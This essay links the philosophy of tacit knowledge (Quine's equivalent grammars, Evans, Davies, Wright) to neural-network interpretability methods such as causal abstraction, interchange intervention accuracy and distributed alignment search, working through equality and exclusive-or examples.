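Johnson and Lepore find two challenges in Quine's article. The first is to explain how there could be any evidence that a speaker uses one grammar rather than an equivalent one, and the second is to produce such evidence. They imagine a world in which people write down their own grammar under hypnosis. This example would meet the first challenge, but it wouldn't show that anyone in the actual world has such evidence. Johnson and Lepore think the second challenge is closer to Quine's intentions. Evans clearly meets the first, which is close to the demand for a criterion in the 1970 article. He also meets the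 second when the choice is between a list and a structured theory, where everyday observation is enough. It is much less clear that he meets it for the equivalent grammars Quine had in mind.

### Twenty axioms or twenty-one

Wright noticed that Evans described only twenty states, although the structured theory has twenty-one axioms. No state corresponds to the combining rule, and Evans's definitions don't require one. A speaker with the disposition for "a" already judges correctly whenever he hears "a" joined to a predicate he understands, so the twenty dispositions include the ability to combine names with predicates. Yet without the combining rule, nobody could derive the meaning of any sentence from the other twenty axioms. Wright concluded that Evans had not given a satisfactory account of what the axioms describe.

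One could instead conclude that Evans had described the states for a slightly different theory. The blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) sets out the third theory that philosophers usually compare with Evans's two. This theory has no separate combining rule and puts the same information into each predicate's axiom. Its axiom for "F" is that a sentence joining a name to "F" is true if and only if the person the name denotes is bald. It has twenty axioms, ten for the predicates and ten for the names. The theory with a separate rule has twenty-one, which is five percent more. Davies discussed the comparison in a 1987 article in the journal *Mind*, whose title includes the question "can a 5% difference matter?"

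The difference can matter if tacit knowledge requires more than one disposition per word. Davies required that the causal structure in the speaker mirror the structure of the theory's derivations, so when two derivations share an axiom, the corresponding abilities must share a cause. According to the summary of his account in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory* (Heal 1994), each axiom must have a separate element inside the person that mediates between what he starts from and what he concludes. Derivations from the twenty-one axioms all use the combining rule, so a speaker who tacitly knows that theory has one inner element at work in all hundred sentences. No element has so wide a role in a speaker who tacitly knows the twenty-axiom theory. A speaker who forgets a name or a predicate loses ten sentences under either theory.

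The way a speaker revises his understanding can distinguish the two theories. Suppose that speakers start using their sentences to describe the past, so that "Fa" comes to mean that John was bald, and that one speaker learns of the change from "Fa" alone. If he has a single state for the combining rule, he can adjust it and understand all hundred sentences in the new way. If each predicate's state includes its own instructions for combining, adjusting the one for "F" changes only the ten sentences that contain "F". If he works from the list, only "Fa" changes. He might also guess that the other sentences have changed and deliberately reinterpret them, so the test must use revisions that spread without deliberate reasoning.

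Davies also had a reason not to rely on patterns of loss. He imagined a speaker who stores the meanings of the hundred sentences separately, in a memory with ten rows and ten columns of cells. Each cell needs two kinds of nutrient, one supplied row by row and the other column by column, so a blocked supply line wipes out all ten sentences that share a particular name or predicate. The losses look like those of someone who knows the structured theory, but the speaker has only a list. Each supply line is a common cause of ten abilities, but it has nothing to do with what the ten sentences mean.

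The nutrients do not help this speaker revise his entries. If he learns that "a" denotes Jack and not John, and corrects his entry for "Fa", the other nine entries containing "a" stay uncorrected. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* objects that there may be an equivalent of the nutrient story for revision, because revision also shows only a pattern of causes and effects. But a mechanism that rewrote the other nine entries whenever one changed would have to turn "John is happy" into "Jack is happy" without changing "happy", and do the same for every other predicate. It would have to separate what the name contributes from what the predicate contributes, which looks very much like having a state for the name. The objection is strongest on the question of what makes a mechanism informational and not merely causal, because Davies's appeal to revision relies on that distinction without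 fully explaining it.

Heal uses an example to show how permissive the mirror requirement is. She imagines a person who has a spare heart without knowing it, and who predicts other people's heart rates by unconsciously running experiments on it. When asked about a man who has just climbed three flights of stairs, he finds himself thinking "120 beats a minute". The size of the heart, its layout and the resilience of its muscle each affect a whole group of his predictions, just as the axioms of a theory of hearts would. Heal argues that, by Davies's standard, he has a tacit theory of hearts simply because he has a heart to consult. The example counts against calling every such state knowledge. It is a weaker objection to Evans's answer to Quine, because the spare heart still has one definite causal structure.

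### Wright's remaining objections

Wright also asked why the evidence should favour the structured theory of meaning. A theorist could keep the list and add some hypotheses about causes, for instance that a single neural state helps explain the speaker's understanding of every sentence containing "a". This would account for all the facts about learning and forgetting without any claim about what "a" denotes. Wright later suggested that the states might be sensitive only to the syntax of the sentences, meaning which words occur in them and where.

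The philosopher Alexander Miller replied that any theory that has to deliver the meanings of sentences to be satisfactory is a theory of meaning, whatever its axioms are about. This may settle what to call the theory, but it doesn't explain what makes the state for "a" a state about John. Still, Wright's supplemented list attributes common causes to the speaker, so he concedes the difference that matters for Quine's problem about grammar, which is between people who have memorised a list and people who understand sentences word by word.

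A further objection is that Evans's definitions are circular. They explain knowing whom "a" denotes in terms of knowing the conditions for satisfying predicates, and explain that in terms of knowing whom names denote. Wright accepts that some circularity is natural, because understanding a name partly consists in being able to combine it with predicates. But he thinks a proper description of a disposition should specify both what it is a disposition to do and the circumstances that bring it out. It would be unsatisfying to define a ductile metal as one that behaves in a certain way alongside some other property, if that property showed itself only in ductile things.

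*Functionalism and tacit knowledge of grammar* (Balcarras, 2023) notes that functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, typically define belief and desire in terms of each other. Evans's defenders could likewise avoid the vicious circle by defining all twenty states together, as the set of states that jointly produce the speaker's judgments in the right pattern. But the definition would then depend entirely on the pattern, which causes trouble when two theories have the same pattern.

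Wright also objected to Evans's deference to neurophysiology. He thought the evidence from learning and loss would determine which neurophysiological theory people accepted, not the other way round. He added that it isn't clear how to tell whether neural states are the same or distinct. This is a serious problem because Evans's criterion depends on counting them. The state for "a" might be a pattern across thousands of cells, many of which also belong to the state for "b". Whether that counts as one state or several depends on which ways of dividing up the brain are legitimate, and Evans gave no rule for this.

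Wright proposed studying speakers the way a theorist might study homing pigeons. To understand how a pigeon finds its way home, the theorist could first write a program that would guide a device home from unfamiliar places, and then investigate whether the bird embodies the program. Nobody would credit the pigeon with beliefs about the program. Wright saw no reason in principle why there should be exactly one neural state for each axiom. This fits real brains better than Evans's one-to-one correspondence, but that correspondence was what ruled out the structured theory for a speaker who had memorised the list. If an axiom may be spread over many states, or one state may combine many axioms, the proposal needs an account of when a brain embodies one program and not another that gives the same results. Wright himself said that the notion of embodying information urgently needed clarifying.

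### Grammars that agree on every tree

Evans's criterion distinguishes a list from a structured theory because their axioms cover different ranges of sentences, so it could also distinguish some grammars that assign the same trees to every sentence.

Balcarras gives a pair of this kind. Every minimalist grammar, a type Chomsky introduced in the 1990s, is strongly equivalent to a multiple context-free grammar. The two have different rules, and the multiple context-free grammar's set of rules is exponentially larger. In principle, neuroscientists could find mechanisms in a speaker that correspond to the larger set and not to the smaller. That would be a reason to attribute the larger grammar to the speaker, even if it looked clumsy. Patterns of loss could also differ. If one grammar covers several constructions with a single rule, a single injury could remove them all, whereas under the other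 grammar we would expect an injury to remove only some of them.

The two Danish schoolboys might differ in this way too. If Jespersen's grammar covers with one rule what the older textbook covers with five, a boy who forgets Jespersen's rule should lose all at once what the other boy could lose one rule at a time. No one has reported such a finding about real speakers with equivalent grammars, but it is fairly clear what it would look like.

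### The same shape with different contents

Two theories can be easy to tell apart even if they have the same number of axioms, used in the same places in the same derivations. For example, if one theory matches "a" with John and "b" with Harry, and the other swaps them, they give "Fa" different meanings, and the speaker's ordinary judgments will decide between them.

The hard cases are theories that have different axioms for the words but give every sentence the same truth conditions. For example, we can change a theory so that "a" denotes the set whose only member is John, instead of John himself, and treat the other nine names likewise. We can also change "F" so that an object satisfies it if and only if the object is a set whose only member is bald, and change the other predicates to match. The combining rule stays the same. "Fa" is then true if and only if the set whose only member is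 John is a set whose only member is bald, which is the case exactly when John is bald. All the other sentences also keep their truth conditions, although the axioms for all twenty words have changed.

Both theories make the same predictions about learning, forgetting and revising. Learning a tenth name adds ten sentences, forgetting one removes ten, and changing the combining rule affects all hundred. They also require the same number of inner states with the same connections, so a complete description of the causes inside the speaker's head would fit both equally well.

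Evans held that speakers need not possess the concepts that theorists use to describe their tacit states, so he can't easily object that ordinary speakers aren't thinking about sets. He could insist that the derivation end with the speaker's ordinary belief that John is bald. The theory about sets would then need an additional step from the set to its member, and one could look for a state underlying that step. But it would be hard to distinguish such a state from a slightly more complicated state underlying the combining rule.

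Christopher Peacocke's version of the mirror requirement helps more here. He held that a state carrying the meaning of "man" must connect with the speaker's possession of the concept *man* and his ability to recognise the word. Similarly, the state for "a" might have to connect with whatever lets the speaker recognise John. John can walk into the room and change what the speaker believes, whereas a set cannot cause anything. This is a good reason to prefer the theory about John, but it depends on a further view about what makes a state about something, not on the number and arrangement of the states.

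Balcarras argues that the problem is general. A brain state counts as storing an axiom only under some way of pairing brain states with axioms. Given a pairing under which a certain state stores "'a' denotes John", we can make a second by replacing every axiom with its counterpart about sets. This changes neither the brain nor the causes and effects of its states. So if causal role alone makes a state one of knowing the first theory, the same state is also one of knowing the second. Each pairing can be defined from the other, so the second can't be rejected as artificial just because we defined it from the first.

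Balcarras applies this to the mirror requirement with an imaginary speaker, Floyd, whose language is just like English except that every definite description of 100,000 words or more means the same as "the cat". A rival grammar is the same, except that these descriptions mean "the mouse". A defender of Evans would want to say that something in Floyd leads to a state with the content *cat*, and nothing in him to one with the content *mouse*. Balcarras asks what gives the state that content. If it is the state's role in the theory, the swapped pairing fills that role equally well. If the state has it by being an ordinary belief, the requirement is false, because a student could learn the axioms of her own grammar in a phonology class without coming to believe everything that follows from them.

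Floyd's case is less worrying than it first appears, because it concerns only expressions too long for anyone to use. (Balcarras uses 100,000 words as a stand-in for that length, but a much larger number would work too.) When people do use a word, its connections with things in the world can help fix its content. Much of the problem also disappears for grammars in Quine's narrower sense. Two grammars that differ only in whether they label a category "X" or "noun phrase" have the same consequences for everything a speaker does and everything that happens in his head, so the difference is one of notation, like that between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Theories of meaning can differ in more than notation, since John and the set containing him are different things.

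### Two ways of dividing a sentence

Quine's "ABC" is a different problem because the rival theories put the same sentence together in different ways. Evans's sentences have only two words, so this difference can't arise in his language. It can arise if we add a third position and allow ten words in each position, which makes a thousand sentences. The left-grouping theory combines A with B and then adds C. The right-grouping theory combines B with C and then adds A. Both theories have thirty axioms for words and two combining rules.

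The evidence from learning and forgetting no longer distinguishes the two theories. On either theory, a speaker who forgets a word loses one hundred sentences, and one who loses either of the combining rules loses all thousand. The evidence also fails to distinguish the grammars for strings of a's. A speaker who lost "S becomes aS" from one grammar, or "S becomes Sa" from the other, could produce only the one-letter string "a". A speaker with either grammar who lost "S becomes a" could not finish a string.

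Matching each axiom with a cause is therefore not enough to show how a speaker groups the words. Davies's requirement does better because it also applies to the derivation. On the left-grouping theory, the speaker works out a meaning for AB on the way to a meaning for the whole sentence, so there should be an inner state that depends on the words in positions A and B but not on the word in position C. On the right-grouping theory, there should be a state that depends on B and C but not on A. The two theories therefore differ about the speaker's inner states, much as the two ways of adding 2, 3 and 5 produce different intermediate sums.

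Behaviour could still provide some evidence if the parts also occur elsewhere. Suppose the language also has one hundred short sentences of the form BC. On the right-grouping theory, one rule can form both these sentences and the BC part of the long ones, so a single injury could remove all eleven hundred. On the left-grouping theory, the short sentences need another rule, so a speaker could lose them and keep the long ones, or the reverse. But a speaker might have two separate copies of the same rule, or one general mechanism for combining any two things. To be certain, an investigator would have to look for the intermediate states themselves.

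Even then, the criterion doesn't guarantee a single answer. A speaker might form a meaning for AB and a meaning for BC and use both, which is plausible for English because some constructions favour one division and some the other. Each theory would then describe a real cause of what he understands, and further evidence about his brain wouldn't single out one of them as the grammar he follows. Or he might take in all three words at once and have no intermediate state. Davies later doubted whether connectionist networks, as artificial neural networks were then called, have the separate inner causes that tacit knowledge requires.

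Researchers can find such a state in a neural network and change it at will, which nobody can yet do in a person. They set part of the network to the value it takes on a different input and observe the effect on the output.

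## A network that judges whether two pairs match

In the hierarchical equality task, someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs match. The pairs match if each contains two identical objects or each contains two different ones. For example, two diamonds match two smiling faces, and a diamond with a circle matches a smiling face with a frowning one. Two diamonds do not match a smiling face with a frowning one.

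Psychologists use the task to study abstract thought because it requires a judgment about a relation between relations. Adult humans and chimpanzees can do it, and so can two-year-olds with some explicit help from symbols. Pigeons have not succeeded so far. Neural networks have learned to generalise correctly on tasks like this, although some researchers had argued that they would be unable to.

The natural method is to compare the objects within each pair, then check whether the two results agree. But someone who had memorised the correct response to every combination would give the same answers. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use the task to ask a version of Quine's question about grammars, namely what it takes for a system to run one algorithm rather than another with the same outputs.

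### The algorithm as a causal model

Geiger, Harding and Icard write the natural method as a small circuit in which each object is either 0 or 1. The input variables A1 and A2 hold the first pair, and A3 and A4 hold the second. The inner variable B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 are the same and 0 if they differ, and B2 does the same for A3 and A4. The output C is 1, meaning "match", if B1 and B2 are the same, and 0 if they differ. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), B1 is 1, B2 is 0 and C is 0.

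This circuit is a causal model, which is a set of variables, each with a function that determines its value from the values of others. An intervention replaces one of these functions with a constant. Suppose someone sets B1 to 0 while the input stays at (1, 1, 0, 1). B1 then no longer depends on A1 and A2, and C becomes 1 because B1 and B2 are both 0. No input could put the circuit into this state, because the first two objects are the same but B1 has the value for "different".

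An interchange intervention keeps one input, the base, but sets a variable to the value it has on a second input, the source. With (1, 1, 0, 1) as the base and (1, 0, 0, 0) as the source, B1 is set to 0 and C becomes 1, as before. In the circuit, it would be simpler to set B1 to 0 directly. The method is much more useful in a neural network, where a researcher may not know which activations represent "different" but can still copy them from a run in which the pair differs.

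### A network built by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard also give a neural network that solves the task, with weights they chose by hand. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output neuron. Every neuron replaces a negative result with zero.

| Layer | Activations, before replacing negative results with zero |
|---|---|
| First hidden layer | h1 = x1 − x2, h2 = x2 − x1, h3 = x3 − x4, h4 = x4 − x3 |
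| Second hidden layer | g1 = h1 + h2 − h3 − h4, g2 = h3 + h4 − h1 − h2, g3 = h1 + h2, g4 = h3 + h4 |
| Output | y = g1 + g2 − 0.99 g3 − 0.99 g4 |

The network's answer is "match" if y is 0 and "no match" if y is positive. If the first two inputs are the same, h1 and h2 are both 0, so their sum is 0. If the inputs differ, one of h1 and h2 is 1 and the other is 0, so their sum is 1. The sum h3 + h4 works the same way for the second pair.

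The paper prints the last two output weights as 0.99 without the minus signs. With those weights the network would fail at its own task, because y would be 1.98 whenever both pairs differ, and the answer would be "no match". Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, describe a larger version of the network, and their formula subtracts the two terms, so the plus signs are presumably a misprint. (With inputs of 0 and 1, the network would also work without these terms. They matter in the larger version, where two pairs can both differ but by different amounts.)

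To compare the network with the circuit, we match the variable B1 to the neurons h1 and h2 together, B2 to h3 and h4, and C to the output neuron. Nothing in the circuit corresponds to the second hidden layer. B1 is 1 when h1 and h2 are equal, and 0 otherwise.

Now we can perform the interchange intervention from the circuit on the network. We run it on the base, but with h1 and h2 set to the values they take on the source:

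| | Base (1, 1, 0, 1) | Source (1, 0, 0, 0) | Base, with h1 and h2 from the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1, h2 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| h3, h4 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| g1, g2, g3, g4 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Output y | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Network's answer | no match | no match | match |
| Circuit's answer | no match | no match | match |

The network outputs "no match" on both inputs, but "match" when it combines the first comparison from one with the second comparison from the other, as the circuit predicts. The network and the circuit agree on every such swap because, after the swap, h1 + h2 depends only on the source's first pair, h3 + h4 depends only on the base's second pair, and the output is 0 exactly when the two sums are equal. With sixteen possible bases and sixteen possible sources, there are 256 swaps of B1. For the larger version, which has three shapes and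 so 81 inputs, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues used a program to check all the swaps. There are 6,561 ways to choose a base and one source, and 531,441 ways to choose a base and a separate source for each inner variable.

The test can fail even at a neuron that carries the right information. The neuron g3 is 1 exactly when the first pair differs, so observation alone might suggest that the network stores the first comparison there. But suppose the base is (1, 1, 0, 0) and g3 takes the value 1 from a source whose first pair differs. The circuit's answer changes to "no match", while the network still answers "match" because g1 and g2 still reflect the base's first pair. Over all 256 swaps of g3, the network gives the predicted answer 160 times, or 62.5 percent. In 128 of the 256, the swap makes no difference because the base and the source already agree on whether the first pair matches.

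### Matching interventions

In the general definition, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons, and any neurons that remain go into a group that the algorithm ignores. For each variable, a function turns the activations of its group into a value of the variable. Together these functions translate a state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and this translation is usually written τ. It also determines which intervention on the algorithm, ω(*i*), corresponds to an intervention *i* on the network. Writing *L* for the network (the low-level system) and *H* for the algorithm (the high-level one), the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if

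τ(Run(*L* after *i*)) = Run(*H* after ω(*i*))

for every intervention *i* that has a counterpart. In other words, intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same values as making the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. Causal abstraction is the broader name for relations of this kind.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that every such translation consists of three steps. In the example, the first step drops the second hidden layer. The second step combines h1 and h2 into one variable, and h3 and h4 into another. The third step treats the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the same value, because both mean that the pair differs.

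The phrase "that has a counterpart" excludes some interventions. For example, someone could set h1 and h2 both to 0.5, though no input does this. Equal values should mean that the pair is the same, but these sum to 1, so the rest of the network would respond as if the pair differed. If that intervention counted, the circuit would not be an abstraction of the network. The definition excludes it by leaving the translation undefined for activations that no input produces.

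Constructive abstraction either holds or fails, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this makes partial or imperfect explanations hard to reason about. In practice, researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. If there are *N* inputs and each swap uses one source,

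IIA = (number of base–source pairs on which the outputs agree) ÷ *N*²

IIA compares only outputs, whereas the equation for constructive abstraction compares every variable. If the source were always the same as the base, the swaps would change nothing, and IIA would be the network's ordinary accuracy.

### Variables spread over several neurons

In networks that learn their weights, a variable rarely has a group of neurons to itself. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that determines whether two inputs are both 1. It has two hidden neurons:

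h1 = 0.94 x1 − 0.34 x2 and h2 = 0.34 x1 + 0.94 x2

The network outputs "yes" if h1 + h2 − 1.8 is positive, and it is correct on all four inputs. The obvious algorithm copies each input into its own inner variable and outputs "yes" if both variables are 1. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, setting the first inner variable to its source value changes the algorithm's output to "yes". But setting h1 to its source value gives the network a total of 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so its output is still "no".

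The hidden layer represents both inputs, but along axes tilted relative to those of the neurons. If we plot h1 and h2 as coordinates, the four possible inputs form a square tilted by 20 degrees. On axes tilted by the same amount, the first coordinate is x1 and the second is x2. We can therefore turn the axes, swap the first coordinate, and turn them back. The hidden neurons then have activations 0.60 and 1.28, the total is 0.08, and the answer is "yes", as the algorithm predicts. The algorithm seemed to fail only because we had assumed that each variable must have its own neuron.

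*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) calls the function that re-describes the activations an alignment map. It turns each layer's activations into the same number of new values, and it must be invertible, so that any set of new values can be turned back into activations. A researcher applies the map to the activations from the base and the source, replaces some of the base's new values with the source's, applies the inverse and runs the rest of the network. Here the alignment map was a rotation, but the definition allows any invertible function.

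Geiger, Harding and Icard call this kind of re-description a translation. They propose that a system runs an algorithm only if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system. They leave open whether this condition is also sufficient.

Distributed alignment search, the method of Geiger, Wu and colleagues, finds a suitable rotation automatically. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer of the network and the number of rotated dimensions to assign to each variable. The search learns the rotation much as a network learns its weights, by trying many interchange interventions and reducing the difference between the network's outputs and the algorithm's predictions. The network's weights stay fixed while the search changes how its activations are described. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that also learns how many dimensions each variable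 needs.

### What the search found

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on the hierarchical equality task. Each object was a list of random numbers, and the network was right every time, even on objects it had not seen in training. They then ran the search for three algorithms that all solve the task perfectly. The first computes both comparisons before combining them. The second computes only the first pair's comparison and leaves the rest to the final step. The third merely stores the first object and leaves all the comparing to the final step. These are the highest accuracies they found:

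| Inner variables of the algorithm | IIA, first hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Third hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comparisons | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| First comparison only | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Guessing would give about 0.50. The rotation was essential, because without it the highest accuracy for both comparisons was 0.73. The figures are somewhat inflated, because they come from the same interventions that the search used to learn the rotation and each is the best of three runs. But the difference between 1.00 and 0.52 is too large to be explained by this inflation.

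All three algorithms give the same answers, but the interventions count strongly against the third. So the test can distinguish between procedures with the same outputs, which speakers' verdicts on sentences cannot do. The first two algorithms are compatible, since merging B2 into the final step of the first gives the second.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues also checked whether the rotated dimensions for the first comparison held its result or the two objects themselves, which a later layer could then compare. They then searched those dimensions for a part that stored the identity of the first object. The best accuracy was 0.51, so the network seems to keep the result of the comparison and discard the objects.

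The same check had a different result on BERT, a language model tested on pairs of sentences such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and "A man is talking to someone in a car". The first sentence entails the second because a taxi is a car. If both sentences contain "not", the direction of entailment reverses. An algorithm with one variable for whether the first word entails the second, and another for whether there is a negation, had an IIA of 1.00 in the ninth layer. But the dimensions that seemed to hold the entailment could be split into one part for each word with an accuracy of up to 0.98. They were closer to a record of the words "taxi" and "car" than to a judgment that taxis are cars. A perfect IIA for a variable therefore does not show that the network has computed the variable's value by that layer. The layer may only hold the information that a later layer will use to compute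 it.

A search that tries so many rotations might find an algorithm that the network doesn't implement. To test this, Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran it on untrained networks with random weights, which do no better than chance on the task. The search could not raise the accuracy in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the sixteen-number input, because there was then much more random structure to search.

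### A second circuit that becomes the first

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a second circuit for the task, also with two inner variables. D1, like B1, is 1 if A1 and A2 are the same. D2 depends on all four inputs and is 1 if the pairs match and 0 if they do not. The output C copies D2 and does not depend on D1.

The two circuits give the same answer to every input but respond differently to direct interventions. On (1, 1, 0, 1), both give 0. Setting B1 to 0 in the first circuit changes the answer to 1, but setting D1 to 0 in the second has no effect because nothing depends on D1. Suppose we match D1 with B1 and, for every possible base and source, replace each variable's value in the base with its value in the source. The second circuit's answer never changes, while the first circuit's answer changes in half of the cases, when the two values in the first pair are the same in either the base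 or the source but not both. The IIA is therefore 50 percent.

Yet the second circuit can be translated into the first. Let B1 be D1, and let B2 be 1 if D1 and D2 are equal and 0 if they are not:

| D1, D2 | B1, B2 |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each row has a different result, so the translation is invertible. The translation works because the second comparison has the same result as the first if the pairs match and the opposite result if they do not, so anyone who knows the first comparison and the whole answer can work out the second. B2 is therefore 1 exactly when A3 and A4 are the same. The output is a copy of D2, and the table shows that D2 is 1 exactly when B1 and B2 are equal, so all the functions are now those of the first circuit.

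To set the translated variable B1 to 0 without changing B2, we have to fix D1 at 0 and also replace the function for D2 with one that ignores A1 and A2 and returns 1 if A3 and A4 differ. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), D2 then becomes 1, and the output becomes 1, as in the first circuit. If we allow such changes, swaps of B1 have an IIA of 100 percent.

A rotation could not have achieved this. Suppose D1 and D2 are two neurons with activations of 0 or 1, and the answer is "match" when D2's activation is above one half. After a swap along rotated axes, D2's activation is the sum of a contribution from the source and one from the base. We can combine two sources, one whose first pair is the same and one whose first pair differs, with two bases, one whose second pair is the same and one whose second pair differs. The algorithm requires a sum above one half when both pairs are the same and when both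 differ, so those two sums must total more than 1. It requires a sum of at most one half for each of the two mixed combinations, so those must total at most 1. Both totals add up the same four contributions, so they are equal, and no rotation can satisfy both requirements.

Whether the two circuits are rivals therefore depends on which interventions we allow. If we may only set the variables as they stand, or rotate them first, the circuits are different algorithms and we can easily find out which one a system runs. If we allow every invertible translation, they differ only in notation. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge the strong intuition that a system built like the second circuit does not really run the first circuit's algorithm, but they are inclined to say that it does in a minimal sense that may explain little. Sutter and colleagues prove that with no restriction on alignment maps,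 almost any network passes the test for any algorithm.

The intuition is hard to dismiss, because the second circuit would still answer correctly without D1. But it is just as hard to insist that only interventions on single variables count, because then the network that checked for two 1s would not count as running an algorithm that it follows almost transparently. The permitted maps need to include the 20-degree rotation and exclude the translation between the circuits, and allowing only linear maps does this. But that restriction is just a convenience unless we have some reason to think that networks store their variables linearly.

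### The causal test and Evans's criterion

Interchange interventions test for something like the single inner state that Evans wanted behind each axiom. In the hand-built network, a researcher can take the activations h1 = 1 and h2 = 0 from a run in which the first pair differs and insert them into runs with any second pair. To pass the test, the network must then output "match" when the second pair differs and "no match" when its members are the same. Similarly, the state for the name "a" has to make the right contribution when combined with any predicate.

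The test also distinguishes a list from a structured procedure, as Evans intended. A network could solve the 0-and-1 version of the task with sixteen hidden neurons, each active on just one of the sixteen inputs, and an output neuron that adds up the activations of the eight neurons for matching pairs. This network corresponds to the speaker who has memorised a hundred sentences. No group of its neurons or set of rotated dimensions can serve as B1, for the same reason as in the second circuit. The output after a swap is the sum of one contribution from the source and one from the base, and no such sum gives the right answer in all four combinations.

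Wright complained that Evans gave no way to tell whether two neural states are the same or distinct. Causal abstraction offers one. The activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) are physically different, but they count as the same value of B1 because exchanging one for the other never changes the answer. This is an improvement, but it only works once someone has chosen an alignment map. Wright's question about how to divide up the brain therefore remains, now as a question about which maps to permit.

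The two standards differ more over rules. The circuit uses the same function in three places to check whether two things are the same. If a speaker tacitly knew a single axiom for sameness, Evans would expect a single state to be involved in all three comparisons. The hand-built network has separate weights for each, so damage to its comparison of the first pair could leave the second intact. The network still passes the causal test perfectly, because the test checks only for the results of the comparisons, not whether they have a common source. In this respect the test is closer to Davies's requirement that inner states mirror the steps of a derivation. It could reveal a speaker's intermediate meaning for AB, but not whether the same rule combines A with B and AB with C.

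The test examines a finished network with fixed weights. It also doesn't use the evidence Evans relied on, about how abilities are learned or lost, which could distinguish the two circuits even if we allow every translation. If either B1 or B2 gets stuck at 1, the first circuit is right on only eight of the sixteen inputs. If D1 gets stuck, the second circuit is still right on all sixteen. An injury affects the variables a system physically has, whatever translation a theorist prefers. For the same reason, injuries are a poor guide to variables that are spread over several neurons. In the network with the 20-degree tilt, each hidden neuron carries part of both inputs, so damage to either neuron disturbs both variables.

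Learning might be more informative. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a child who can do the task with shapes and faces, and who can also tell up arrows from down arrows. If she uses the first circuit's algorithm, she should be able to match a pair of shapes with a pair of arrows just by treating the arrows as new values of A3 and A4. This resembles Evans's prediction that a speaker who learns a tenth name will at once understand ten new sentences. Interchange interventions on shapes and faces alone would not show whether the child, or a network, could do this. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that running an algorithm, in their sense, is not enough to predict how a system will learn. To get Evans's kind of evidence about a network, a researcher would also have to damage the network or train it further and see which abilities change together.

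## A small exclusive-or network with thousands of valid explanations

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried three algorithms on their equality network and could reject one of them. The network was too large for anyone to try all the others. To find out how many explanations pass the usual tests, Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough for a computer to list the candidates and check each one.

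The task was exclusive-or. Given two inputs, A and B, that are each 0 or 1, the answer is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A menu that offers "soup or salad" usually means exclusive-or, because the price doesn't cover both. One way to work out the answer is to check that there is at least one 1 and that there are not two:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

Another is to check whether A is 1 without B, or B is 1 without A:

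(A and not B) or (B and not A)

Call these the not-both formula and the either-alone formula. They always give the same answer, but they get there through different intermediate values:

| A, B | At least one | Not both | A alone | B alone | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two formulas are to exclusive-or what Quine's two grammars are to English.

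### Circuit first or algorithm first

The example network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and it computes exclusive-or perfectly. Méloux and colleagues searched it for explanations in the two ways interpretability researchers generally use.

In the circuit-first search, researchers first find which part of the network does the computation, then work out what it computes. A circuit here is a set of the network's neurons and connections that includes at least one path from input to output. Méloux and colleagues listed every circuit and ran each one with the rest of the network removed. They called a circuit perfect if it gave the right answer on all the test data.

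They then tried to interpret each neuron in a perfect circuit as a logic gate, a simple operation on 0s and 1s such as "and" or "or". A neuron often allows more than one reading. Suppose a neuron adds A and B, so its activation is 0, 1, 1 or 2 on the four inputs. If every activation above 0.5 counts as a 1, the neuron computes "or". If only activations above 1.5 count as a 1, it computes "and". They searched the circuit layer by layer and kept every combination of readings in which each neuron's gate agrees with the gates that feed it. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 does not count as a new reading.

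In the algorithm-first search, researchers start with a formula and look for its intermediate values in the network. Distributed alignment search does this using rotations. Méloux and colleagues instead tried every group of whole neurons as the location of each intermediate value, and every way of translating the group's activations into 0 or 1. They measured the IIA each time and called a mapping perfect if the IIA was 1. To avoid counting variants of one mapping separately, they kept only what they called minimal mappings, which were not part of any larger perfect mapping.

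### The counts

The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits in the example network, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The algorithm-first search covered only the not-both and either-alone formulas, although 56 formulas for exclusive-or are shallow enough to fit in this network. Together, the two formulas had 159 perfect minimal mappings, with at least one for each formula.

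The 159 mappings matter more for causal abstraction than the larger figure of 45,543, because they all passed a causal test. A perfect circuit gives the right answers when the rest of the network is removed, which shows that it can do the job alone, but not that it does the job in the intact network. In Quine's terms, the circuit fits the network's behaviour but may not guide it.

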